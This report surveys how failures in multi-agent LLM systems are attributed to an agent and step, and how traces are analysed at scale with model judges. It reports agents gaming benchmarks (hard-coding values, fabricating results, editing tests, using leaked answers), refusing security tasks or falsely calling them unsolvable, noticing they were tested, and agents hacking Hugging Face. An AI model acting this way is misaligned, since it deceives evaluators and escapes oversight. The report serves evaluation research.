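After a judge or test shows that a run failed, someone still has to decide which worker should redo its part or which instruction to change. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. Researchers measure it by agent accuracy, the share of failed runs for which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it identifies the exact step. Identifying the step is usually harder because one agent may act dozens of times in a run.

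### One wrong figure, three agents

Suppose the manager of the online shop asks how much expired discount codes cost in September. The right answer is €650, because 130 orders used such a code and the average discount was €5. This is what the agents do:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead | Asks the data worker how many September orders used an expired code |
| 2 | Data worker | Queries the database and gets 310 for August and 130 for September |
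| 3 | Data worker | Reports 310 orders |
| 4 | Lead | Sends the figure of 310 to the finance worker and asks for the total |
| 5 | Finance worker | Multiplies 310 by €5 and reports €1,550 |
| 6 | Lead | Tells the manager that the codes cost €1,550 |

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, give the usual definition of the step to blame. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In slightly simplified notation, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

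$$i^* = \min\{\,i \mid Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0\,\}$$

where $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ is the run that would have followed a correction at step $i$, and $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one.

The decisive step here is step 3. The database returned the right numbers, and if the data worker had reported 130, the finance worker would have arrived at €650. The lead could also have prevented the failure at step 4 or step 6 by comparing the report with the query result, so a strict reader might call those steps errors too. Step 3 is still the decisive one because the rule is to choose the earliest error.

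If the lead had asked for August orders in step 1, the blame would move to the brief, because the data worker's 310 would have been a correct answer to the wrong question. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has an explicit rule for this. An instruction is the root cause if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out without repairing it. To apply that rule, a reader needs a trace that contains both the manager's question and the lead's brief.

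### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced failure attribution as a task for language models. They published Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, and tested three ways of using a model to identify that agent and step.

The simplest method is to give the model the whole trace and ask which agent and which step caused the failure, which takes a single call. In a step-by-step search, a program shows the model one step at a time and stops when the model first reports an error. In the shop example, a perfect model would stop at step 3. In a binary search, the model picks the half of the trace that contains the error, and the program repeats the process on that half until one step remains. This takes about three calls for 6 steps and about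 eight for 156.

A step-by-step search stops at the first step the model flags, so one false alarm ends it too early. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it gets past 29 sound steps only 23% of the time, so it would usually stop before reaching an error at step 30. A binary search can't recover from a wrong judgment either, because it then discards the half of the trace that contains the error.

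A model that reads a whole trace at once can blame whatever looks most like an error. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3, an agent searched the web with a poor description and got the wrong results. It repeated the mistake at step 21. But the model that read the trace blamed an attempt to open a file, where the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

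### Following information from step to step

Dependency methods work out which steps used the results of which earlier steps. In the shop example, someone working backwards from €1,550 finds that the multiplication at step 5 is correct, but that step 3 has 310 where the database result at step 2 gives 130 for September. The figure therefore went wrong between steps 2 and 3.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this in stages. The system first links instructions to the actions that carried them out, tool calls to their results, and facts to the later steps that used them. A model then lists suspicious steps and checks where each error came from and whether a later step corrected it. Finally, the model compares the candidate steps by judging whether a feasible correction at each one would have saved the run. In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared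 in two rankings. The web agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, the assistant overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA chose step 16, as the human annotators had.

A link between two steps doesn't show whether the later step used the earlier one correctly. BLADE therefore has a model examine the most relevant links one by one and decide whether the receiving step used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the shop, it should find a misreading between steps 2 and 3 and an inherited error between steps 3 and 4. These findings are only evidence, and the model can still identify any step in the trace as the cause of the failure.

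Guo and colleagues measured what each part contributes on four sets of failed runs. Adding the links alone changed step accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points compared with reading the whole trace. Examining how steps used their sources added another 2.4 to 3.4 points. The gains are consistent but modest, and 3.4 points is only two runs in the smallest set, which has 58.

### Comparing repeated runs

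Software testers have long used the idea that code which runs mostly in failing tests is probably faulty. Ge and colleagues apply it to agents with a method called FAMAS. It repeats the failed task 20 times. A model then reduces each log to a list of actions, each with its agent and its result, and groups those that mean the same thing. Each action in the original run gets a suspicion score:

$$S = \alpha K (1+\beta)(1+\gamma), \qquad K = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{uf}} + \frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{cs}}\right)$$

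Here $n_{cf}$ is the number of failed runs that contain the action, $n_{uf}$ the number of failed runs without it, and $n_{cs}$ the number of successful runs that contain it. $K$ is the average of the share of failed runs that contain the action and the share of runs containing the action that failed. $\beta$ is the action's share of everything its agent did across all runs, and $\gamma$ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurs. If the action occurs $f$ times in the original run, $\alpha = 1 + \log_{1/\lambda} f$. Ge and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9 and also use $\lambda$ to give runs that repeat the action slightly less weight in $K$.

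Suppose the shop repeats its task four times. Two of the new runs succeed and two fail because of the same misreading, so with the original failure there are three failures and two successes. No action occurs twice in a run, so $\alpha$ is 1 throughout.

| Step | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | $K$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead asks for the count | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
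| 2. Data worker gets the numbers | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 3. Data worker reports 310 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.08 |
| 4. Lead sends 310 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.92 |
| 5. Finance worker gets €1,550 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.56 |
| 6. Lead reports €1,550 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.92 |

$K$ correctly ranks steps 3 to 6 above the two harmless ones, but it can't separate the error from its consequences because they always occur together. The extra factors make the ranking worse here, putting the decisive step fourth and the finance worker's correct multiplication first, because that worker does only one thing per run.

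Ge and colleagues designed those factors for longer runs in which agents retry. An action that occurs twice in the failed run gets an $\alpha$ of about 7.6, so repetition can outweigh everything else in the formula. This may be why the factors helped most on the longer, hand-crafted runs in Who&When, where they raised step accuracy from 24.1% to 41.4%. On the shorter runs, which come from automatically generated systems, they raised it from 19.8% to 23.8%. FAMAS found the right step in 54 of all 184 runs (29.3%).

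The method took an average of 105 minutes per failure, which is far too slow for a lead that is waiting to continue. It also needs some of the repeated runs to succeed, because if all of them fail in the same way, there is nothing to compare.

### Changing a step and running it again

Repeated runs show which actions tend to accompany failure. To test whether a step caused it, a developer can restore the run to the point just before step 3, replace 310 with 130 and let the agents continue. If the lead now reports €650, the developer has seen the correction change the outcome. A model that only reads the trace can only predict what would have happened. Liao and colleagues use such predictions in their system, which picks up to four candidates and has a model estimate whether a minimal repair of each would have made the run succeed. This takes less work than rerunning the agents and is sometimes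 the only option, but a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

*AgenTracer* (2026) labels failed runs automatically by replaying runs with corrected steps and by planting faults. Its researchers report that a small model trained on these labels beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Deng and colleagues mention two more systems, REFLECT and CausalFlow, that test responsibility by replaying runs with a patch or by intervening on single steps.

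Randomness complicates the test because agents don't behave identically each time. In the shop, two of the four repeated runs succeeded without any repair, so one success after starting the whole task again would prove little. Even if the developer keeps the first three steps fixed, the lead may happen to check the figure this time. A fair test therefore continues the run several times from each version of the step and compares the success rates:

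$$\text{effect of step } i = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } i \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } i \text{ unchanged})$$

If 9 of 10 continuations succeed with 130 and 2 of 10 succeed with 310, the estimated effect is 0.7. With only one continuation per version, both could easily have succeeded or both failed.

The correction also has to fix only the step's own mistake. Replacing €1,550 with €650 at step 6 would always produce the right answer, even if the error began earlier. The replay also needs the files, databases and tool results as they were during the original run, preferably in a copy of the system.

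### What the first tests found

In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported best results on Who&When of 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step. Ge and colleagues tested the same three reading methods with GPT-4o, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Agent, no reference | Step, no reference | Agent, with reference | Step, with reference |
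|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% | | |
| Whole trace | 51.9% | 10.4% | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| Step by step | 28.1% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 19.7% |
| Binary search | 32.0% | 13.5% | 46.5% | 18.6% |

Without the reference answer, all three methods were slightly worse than chance at finding the step, although reading the whole trace was fairly good at finding the agent. The reference helped the two search methods considerably, which makes sense because someone who knows that the answer is €650 can look for the point where the calculation went wrong. A lead with a new task doesn't have the answer, so the results without the reference are the better guide to delegated work.

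### Results with current models

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them with prompting alone. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the shorter runs, at 52.4%, and Opus 4.8 had the best on the longer ones, at 39.3%. Opus 5 scored 35.7% on the longer runs, but there were only 28 of those (and 63 shorter ones), so it was just one run behind Opus 4.8.

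They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's written answers found it in at most 14.3%. The activations may therefore hold useful information that is missing from the written answers. But the classifier was trained on labeled runs, so some of its advantage could come from learning what decisive steps usually look like in this benchmark.

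Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the method has the same name. Reading the whole trace had a step accuracy of 17.9% on all 184 runs in Deng and colleagues' test with the model GLM-5.2, but about 42% in Guo and colleagues' test with Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options. In the GLM-5.2 test, 46.7% of the answers were within one step of the right one, so many of the errors were small. DeFA reached 52.7% exact accuracy with GLM-5.2.

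*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has 12,326 failed runs. According to its abstract, a program exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects an error. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, adds that the dataset keeps only errors that turned success into failure. This gives the labels a firmer basis, because they come from an intervention rather than someone's opinion. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps, and an injected error may stand out more than a natural one. Of the steps that BLADE found had introduced an error, 59.5% were the decisive step in Pro's Magentic-One runs, compared with only 11.9% in Who&When, where the errors are natural.

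LongRCA Bench, at the other extreme, has 1,140 traces of natural failures, averaging 156 steps. Half of them continue for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also built an attribution method, RCTA, which retrieves suspicious steps from the trace and compares them with the instructions that came before. The table gives step accuracy when the method is not given the reference answer. The runs were produced with three agent frameworks, Magentic-One, DyLAN and MetaGPT.

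| Failed runs | Model | Whole trace | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter runs | Jev | 50.0% | 54.0% (BLADE) |
| Who&When, longer runs | Jev | 24.1% | 31.0% (BLADE, binary search) |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Jev | 78.7% | 80.9% (BLADE) |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Jev | 52.6% | 56.6% (BLADE, binary search) |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Jev | 54.3% | 65.4% (BLADE) |
| LongRCA Bench, all 1,140 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.6% | 24.1% (RCTA) |
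| LongRCA Bench, 200-run subset | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 30.0% (RCTA) |
| LongRCA Bench, 200-run subset | Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 31.5% (RCTA) |

On long natural runs, even the best combination misses the exact step more than two-thirds of the time. Accuracy at naming the agent can make performance look better than it is. RCTA named the right agent in 51.1% of the full set, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each source of runs would have scored 40.3%. Length may not be the main difficulty, since the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and workflows, and accuracy within LongRCA Bench didn't consistently fall as the number of steps after the error grew.

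These tests contain only failed runs, so they don't show what a method would do with a successful one. A lead that ran attribution on every delegation would get a culprit each time, even when nothing was wrong.

### Is the problem nearly solved for single agents?

Who&When Pro includes runs by single agents as well as by teams. Naming the agent is trivial when there is only one, so only step accuracy can show how close the problem is to being solved, and DeFA's results allow a rough estimate. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on 300 text runs from Pro, 211 of which came from frameworks that they don't count as multi-agent. At best, DeFA identified the correct step in 241 runs (80.3%), compared with about 70% for reading the whole trace.

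These totals don't separate single-agent from multi-agent runs. If DeFA had found the exact step in 95% of the 211 single-agent runs, it could have done so in only about 41 of the 89 multi-agent runs, or 46%. That is possible but seems unlikely, because it named the right agent in 85.4% of the multi-agent runs. The problem looks closer to solved if a near miss is good enough, since 95.3% of DeFA's answers across all 300 runs were within three steps of an accepted one. But in runs this short, three steps can be a large part of the trace.

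High scores on Pro also need to be checked for leaked labels. Guo and colleagues found that the Magentic-One runs contain a log of the coordinating agent's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the only event that didn't match this log was the injected error. The DyLAN and MetaGPT runs recorded which turns were injected. Guo and colleagues removed these fields before their test, but a method that reads the raw files could find the error without diagnosing it.

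### Locating and naming each error

A developer may want a list of everything that went wrong, not just the decisive step. TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has human annotations for this purpose. According to *SearchAuditor* (2026), TRAIL locates errors in the spans of a single agent's trace and classifies them as reasoning, planning or execution errors. In the shop, such a benchmark could mark the misreading at step 3 as a reasoning error whether or not it affected the final answer.

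Later benchmarks suggest that naming the kind of error is harder than finding it. Pro defines 18 kinds. With GLM-5.2, DeFA named the right kind in 41.0% of the 300 runs, about half its step accuracy, compared with 28.0% for reading the whole trace. The gap is even wider in Aegis-Bench, which has 14 kinds of failure. According to *ASCon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 score of 73.4 for identifying the faulty agents, 22.0 for the kinds of failure and 10.7 for matching the two. Mohammadi's step-checking judge also often found the right step but misnamed the fault.

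### When several steps share responsibility

One objection is that many failures don't have a single cause. Suppose the finance worker in the shop had also used an average discount of €6 instead of €5, so that the lead reported €1,860. Correcting only the data worker's figure would give €780, and correcting only the discount would give €1,550. Both answers are still wrong, so neither worker's mistake is decisive under the usual definition.

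Even when a run contains only one error, the step that gets blamed depends on a convention. Most benchmarks mark the earliest decisive error. TraceElephant, another benchmark of natural failures, marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the shop's original run, that could be as late as step 6, because the lead could have checked the figure until then. A developer might want both, since the first convention identifies the worker that needs correcting and the second identifies the last chance to catch the error.

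People also disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. For 294 of the runs in LongRCA Bench, at least two annotators worked independently. They chose the same agent in 66.1% of comparisons and the same step in only 40.3%, and in 38.1% the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and dropped 60 unclear or poorly supported runs from the 1,200 under review. A method that misses the reference step may therefore have chosen one that a careful person would also choose. This doesn't excuse most of the misses, but it makes 100% accuracy an unrealistic target.

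Some benchmarks accept more than one answer. Pro lists several acceptable answers for some runs, and a prediction that matches any of them counts as correct. In Aegis-Bench, a run can have several faulty agents and several kinds of failure. MP-Bench, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite, allows for several plausible steps. BLAME, a benchmark of simulated rehabilitation clinics and trading teams, requires a yes or no for every component, including hardware and people. If there were two real errors in the shop, this format would let a method blame both workers. It also penalizes a method for blaming everyone. A rule that accepts any listed answer can't do that if the method may name only one.

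*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) introduced BLAME and used it to test whether the agents in a failed run can work out who was responsible. Each agent reviewed its own part and then voted privately on which components were at fault. The combined votes were more accurate than a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to blame the same component, often the wrong one, and letting them question each other didn't recover the lost accuracy. A lead agent that asks its workers what went wrong should therefore collect their answers separately.

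## How are thousands of traces analysed together?

Failure attribution explains one failed run at a time. If the shop's lead delegates thousands of tasks a month, its developers also need to know which faults recur and how often. They can't read every trace, so they read some closely, decide what to look for, and have a model look for it in the rest.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that begins with a question. The analyst assembles the traces, reads some by hand and narrows the question to something visible in a trace. A model or a simple program then searches the traces for it and labels them, and people check a sample of the labels before the analyst counts the results. In the paper's example, agents had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges. The researchers read some of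 the low-scoring runs and found that agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then narrowed their question from whether the results could be trusted to how often agents refused.

### Choosing which traces to read

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate how common a fault is, but it often misses rare ones. If a fault occurs in 1 trace in 200, someone who reads 50 random traces has only a 22% chance of seeing it. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest also choosing traces that look odd, such as successes with suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a token limit, and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

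Odd traces can't be counted as if they were typical. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 delegations failed, and a developer reads 100 failed and 100 successful ones. The worker edited a file outside its brief in 40 of the failures and 5 of the successes. That is 22.5% of the traces the developer read, but failures make up half the sample and only a tenth of the delegations. The estimate has to weight each group by its real share $W_h$:

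$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.085$$

The fault affects about 8.5% of delegations. For live monitoring, Google offers sampling and targeted filters so that customers don't have to pay for a judge to grade every request, but a rate measured on filtered traces applies only to traces that match the filter.

### Turning notes into categories

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known list of failures in multi-agent systems, based on a close reading of 150 traces with the help of six expert annotators. The researchers noted what went wrong, grouped similar problems and revised the groups as they read more, rather than starting from a fixed list. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes, such as ignoring another agent's input, in three groups: faults in the system's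 design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result.

To find out whether the definitions were clear, annotators labeled the same traces independently and compared their labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human annotators reached 0.88. A model that labeled traces with the same definitions agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Together, these two figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.74. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a model that never found anything would also agree with the experts much of the time. (The paper gives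 a further kappa of 0.79, but credits it to the model in one place and to human annotators in another.)

The 0.88 comes from people who had worked out the definitions together, and other teams may not agree as closely. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and trained three annotators on examples. When each annotator had to choose one main category per failure, their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.62. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing one main category is a different task from marking every category that applies.

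Finer categories also tend to be harder to apply. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators' labels overlapped by 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on narrow ones, where 1 means identical sets of labels. In the *MAESTRO* (2026) experiments, three model judges were given the same definitions, but their labels still differed on detailed causes of failure. The judges received only the final response and the correct answer, so missing evidence may explain some of the disagreement.

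### Having a judge label the rest

A keyword search is a sensible first step because it takes almost no effort. Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others because models phrase refusals in many ways. They then wrote a judge rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The judge read whole traces because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

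Dubois and colleagues started with ten traces, then added ten more. They soon found that the judge sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading the trace. The prompt therefore has to make clear where the trace ends and what the judge's job is. Judges also sometimes report things that aren't in the trace, so Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring citations to the relevant messages, which let a person check a label in seconds.

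To validate a judge, a person labels a sample of traces, preferably without seeing the judge's labels. The sample has to include traces the judge didn't flag, because otherwise it can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. On 400 samples, the refusal judge had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused, and it chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model earned these scores. A single researcher labeled the samples, and refusal is a fairly objective category. A judge that looks for vague briefs would probably do worse and would need its own validation.

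How good the labels need to be depends on their purpose. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. This is rare, so a person can easily dismiss the false alarms, and the judge should flag anything suspicious. If the aim is to estimate how common a fault is, or whether it goes along with failure, missed cases and false alarms both distort the answer. (Later statistical correction can remove some of that distortion.)

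### When a definition changes, the count changes

Suppose the shop's developers examine 200 reports in which a worker wrote "all tests pass", and want to know how many of these claims were false.

| What the trace shows | Reports |
|---|---|
| The worker ran no tests | 12 |
| The worker ran only some of the tests | 30 |
| The worker ran all the tests, then changed the code again | 18 |
| The worker ran all the tests on the final code | 140 |

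The rate of false claims is 6% if a claim counts as false only when the worker ran no tests. It is 21% if the worker must have run every test, and 30% if the tests must also have run on the final code. All three definitions are reasonable. Switching from the first to the third would raise the rate fivefold with no change in the workers' behavior, so, as with a change of rubric, the developers would have to relabel the old traces before comparing months.

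While reviewing the validation results in their own example, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models had abandoned a challenge by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. They then expanded the definition of "indirect refusal" to include claims that a challenge is unsolvable. This choice is debatable, since a model may honestly believe that a task is impossible. The scores of 0.998 and 99.0% therefore apply to the old definition, not the expanded one. Kirgis and colleagues advise measuring a judge's accuracy on traces that were not used to refine the rubric.

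### Docent and Inspect Scout

Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, lets analysts upload traces and describe in ordinary language what they are looking for. A model reads the traces and returns those that match. The analyst then uses the model's mistakes to refine the description, often until it becomes a full decision tree.

To use Inspect Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs, the analyst writes a short program called a "scanner". It specifies which messages to read, whether to use keywords or a model, and what form the answer should take. Scout prompts the model for an explanation with links to the messages it cites, and retries if the answer has the wrong format. It can also compare the scanner's labels with human labels from a file, and it keeps finished results when the analyst adds more traces.

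Transluce staff co-wrote the guide by Kirgis and colleagues, and Meridian Labs staff co-wrote the one by Dubois and colleagues. These staff work on the tools and have an interest in wider use of trace analysis. Neither guide tests its tool against a rival.

Google's service also groups failed cases into clusters, and can use either the customer's own list of failure reasons or a ready-made one. A ready-made list saves time, but it may lack a category for a fault specific to the shop, such as a worker that repairs the website but not the phone app. Dubois and colleagues suggest including an "other" category with an explanation, to cover new kinds of fault.

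### Shortcuts behind benchmark scores

The largest published analysis of this kind in this report is by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to analyse 2,184 traces from four of the benchmarks. The questions covered instructions, tool use, self-correction, verification, obstacles in the environment and shortcuts.

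Some agents took shortcuts that a score alone can't show. On CORE-Bench, one agent guessed the results of published research from what it already knew instead of running the code, and another entered made-up values after the script failed. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, an agent hard-coded values to pass the tests. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, in a dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper.

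These eight cases show why someone has to go back to the original passages. The paper describes three of them, and in two the agent found the answer but did not use it. Those two belong in a separate category, because finding the answer can inflate a score only if the agent uses it.

The most serious discovery was that an agent supplied with τ-bench had examples from the test itself in its prompt, which was a flaw in the agent's setup rather than its behavior. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results.

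In checks of at least 30 flagged runs for each of three rubrics, the judge was right in 87%, 94% and 100% of cases. The 100% comes from 31 runs, so it is compatible with a true precision of about 91%. Recall was not measured, because finding missed cases would have meant reading long traces in full, so there may be more shortcuts than the judge flagged.

The frequencies also depend heavily on the rubrics. On AssistantBench, "tool use failure" meant repeating a failed action unchanged, and the judge found it in 32% of failed runs. On SciCode, it meant any error in a tool call, and the judge found it in 98% of failed runs and every successful one, so the category didn't help explain those failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing failed and successful runs in this way before drawing conclusions from any count.

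Even a clear difference between groups of runs doesn't establish a cause. On SciCode, agents that wrote and passed a test of their own succeeded at part of the task in 50% of runs, compared with 27% for the others. Testing may have helped, or the easier tasks may also have been easier to test. Finding out would require rerunning the agents with and without the test, as in failure attribution, but Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford to do so.

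Trace analysis can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in half of them. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, agents solved 20.8% of the 50 tasks in all five attempts. Excluding the faulty tasks raised this to 40.0%, which means agents averaged only 1.6% on the faulty ones. Most of the apparent unreliability on those tasks therefore came from the benchmark.

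### When cheating runs change the result

After a judge or a person labels some runs as cheating, analysts have to decide how to count them. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours with one way of counting the runs marked as cheating and over 270 hours with another.

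Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimated time horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. The effect can be very large. The time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of success against task length falls to 50%. If a model solves most of the long tasks, the curve is nearly flat around that point, so relabeling a few runs can move it a long way. Either estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how those runs were counted.

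A lead faces the same choice on a smaller scale when a worker makes the tests pass by editing them. A success rate based on test results counts that run as a success. The shop's developers should store "passed the tests" and "edited the tests" as separate labels, so that they can recalculate the rate if they later decide to count such runs differently.

### What filtering removes

Analysts usually filter traces before a judge reads them, and each filter can remove evidence. Dubois and colleagues began with a common filter, removing empty and incomplete runs. On AssistantBench, however, a run met the rubric for an environmental obstacle only if the agent gave no final answer, for example because the browser crashed. The judge found such obstacles in 56% of failed runs. An analyst who had first removed every run without a final answer would have found none, and might have blamed the models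 for the crashes.

Filtering messages within a trace carries the same risk. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", from which the model could infer that it was being tested. The tools produced those messages, so a search of only the agent's own words could have missed them.

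Losses also multiply from one stage to the next. If a keyword filter keeps 60% of the faulty traces and a judge then catches 95% of those, the two together catch

$$0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

or 57% of the faults. If the analysts validate the judge only on traces that passed the filter, they will see the 95% and not the 57%. They can estimate the loss by having someone read a random sample of the discarded traces, but only if they have kept them. A filter should therefore select from a stored copy rather than decide what to store.

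A judge also finds mainly what its rubric describes. Kirgis and colleagues built their τ-bench rubric by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, which suited their search for scores that were too low. Finding tasks that were too easy to pass would have required a different starting point. Comparisons between systems can mislead for a similar reason. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of MAST's failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. A single agent will have none of these failures, but that doesn't make it more reliable than a team.

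### Investigating a very large record

These limits matter most when a record is far too large for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Redwood Research, the investigation covered June 26 to July 13.

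Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in a summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* that the evaluators relied on other agents to search the record for harmful actions. The evaluators acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases. They also depended on OpenAI for access, but state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

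When models do most of the reading, positive and negative findings deserve different levels of confidence. If a model flags a harmful action and cites the passage, a person can check that passage. Checking a finding that something never happened requires reading the rest of the record or measuring how often the model misses such things.

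## Where do automated scores differ from human judgement, and why?

Developers who validate a judge by how often it agrees with human labels can mistake a useless judge for a good one. Suppose people accept 90 of the shop's last 100 delegated runs, and a judge passes all 100 without reading them. It agrees with people 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 faulty runs. A second judge catches 8 of the faulty runs and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 sound ones. It is more useful, but it agrees with people only 89% of the time.

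Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, puts these two judges in the right order. If people pass a share $a$ of the runs and the judge passes a share $b$, the agreement to expect by chance is

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

For the judge that passes everything, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 1, so $p_e$ is 0.9. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The second judge passes 83 runs, so $p_e$ is 0.764 and kappa is 0.53.

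Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half of the runs were faulty and the second judge kept the same error rates, its agreement would fall to 85% but its kappa would rise to 0.70. This makes kappas hard to compare between samples with very different success rates, so it helps to know the judge's two error rates as well.

### Four things a score can get right

A developer may want a judge to give the same verdict when it grades a run twice, to grade each run correctly, to rank agents correctly or to estimate their success rates. A judge can do well at one of these and badly at another. In this invented example, three workers each attempt 100 tasks, and three judges count the successes.

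| | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Worker 2 | 70 | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Worker 3 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong verdicts in 300 runs | | 45 | 60 | 15 |

Judge A accepts every success and half of the failures. Its ranking is right, but its success rates are too high and the differences it shows between workers are half their true size. Judge B wrongly fails 10 runs by each worker and wrongly passes 10 others. These errors cancel out, so its success rates are correct, but a lead that relied on it would use 30 faulty results and send back 30 sound ones. Judge C makes the fewest mistakes, but they all favor worker 3, so it wrongly ranks worker 3 above worker 2.

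All three judges could also be perfectly repeatable, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

### From web agents to phone agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an early test of judges on agents' work, compared six experts' labels for 1,302 web agent runs with verdicts from 12 judges and from the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. Even with the best judge, only 69.8% of the accepted runs had succeeded. For the rule-based checks, the figure was 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs they both labeled.

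Those judges are now old, but one result still shows why a judge needs separate validation for each question it answers. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was moderately good at recognizing success but very bad at identifying side effects, such as buying extra products. At most 7.2% of the side effects it reported matched the experts' labels.

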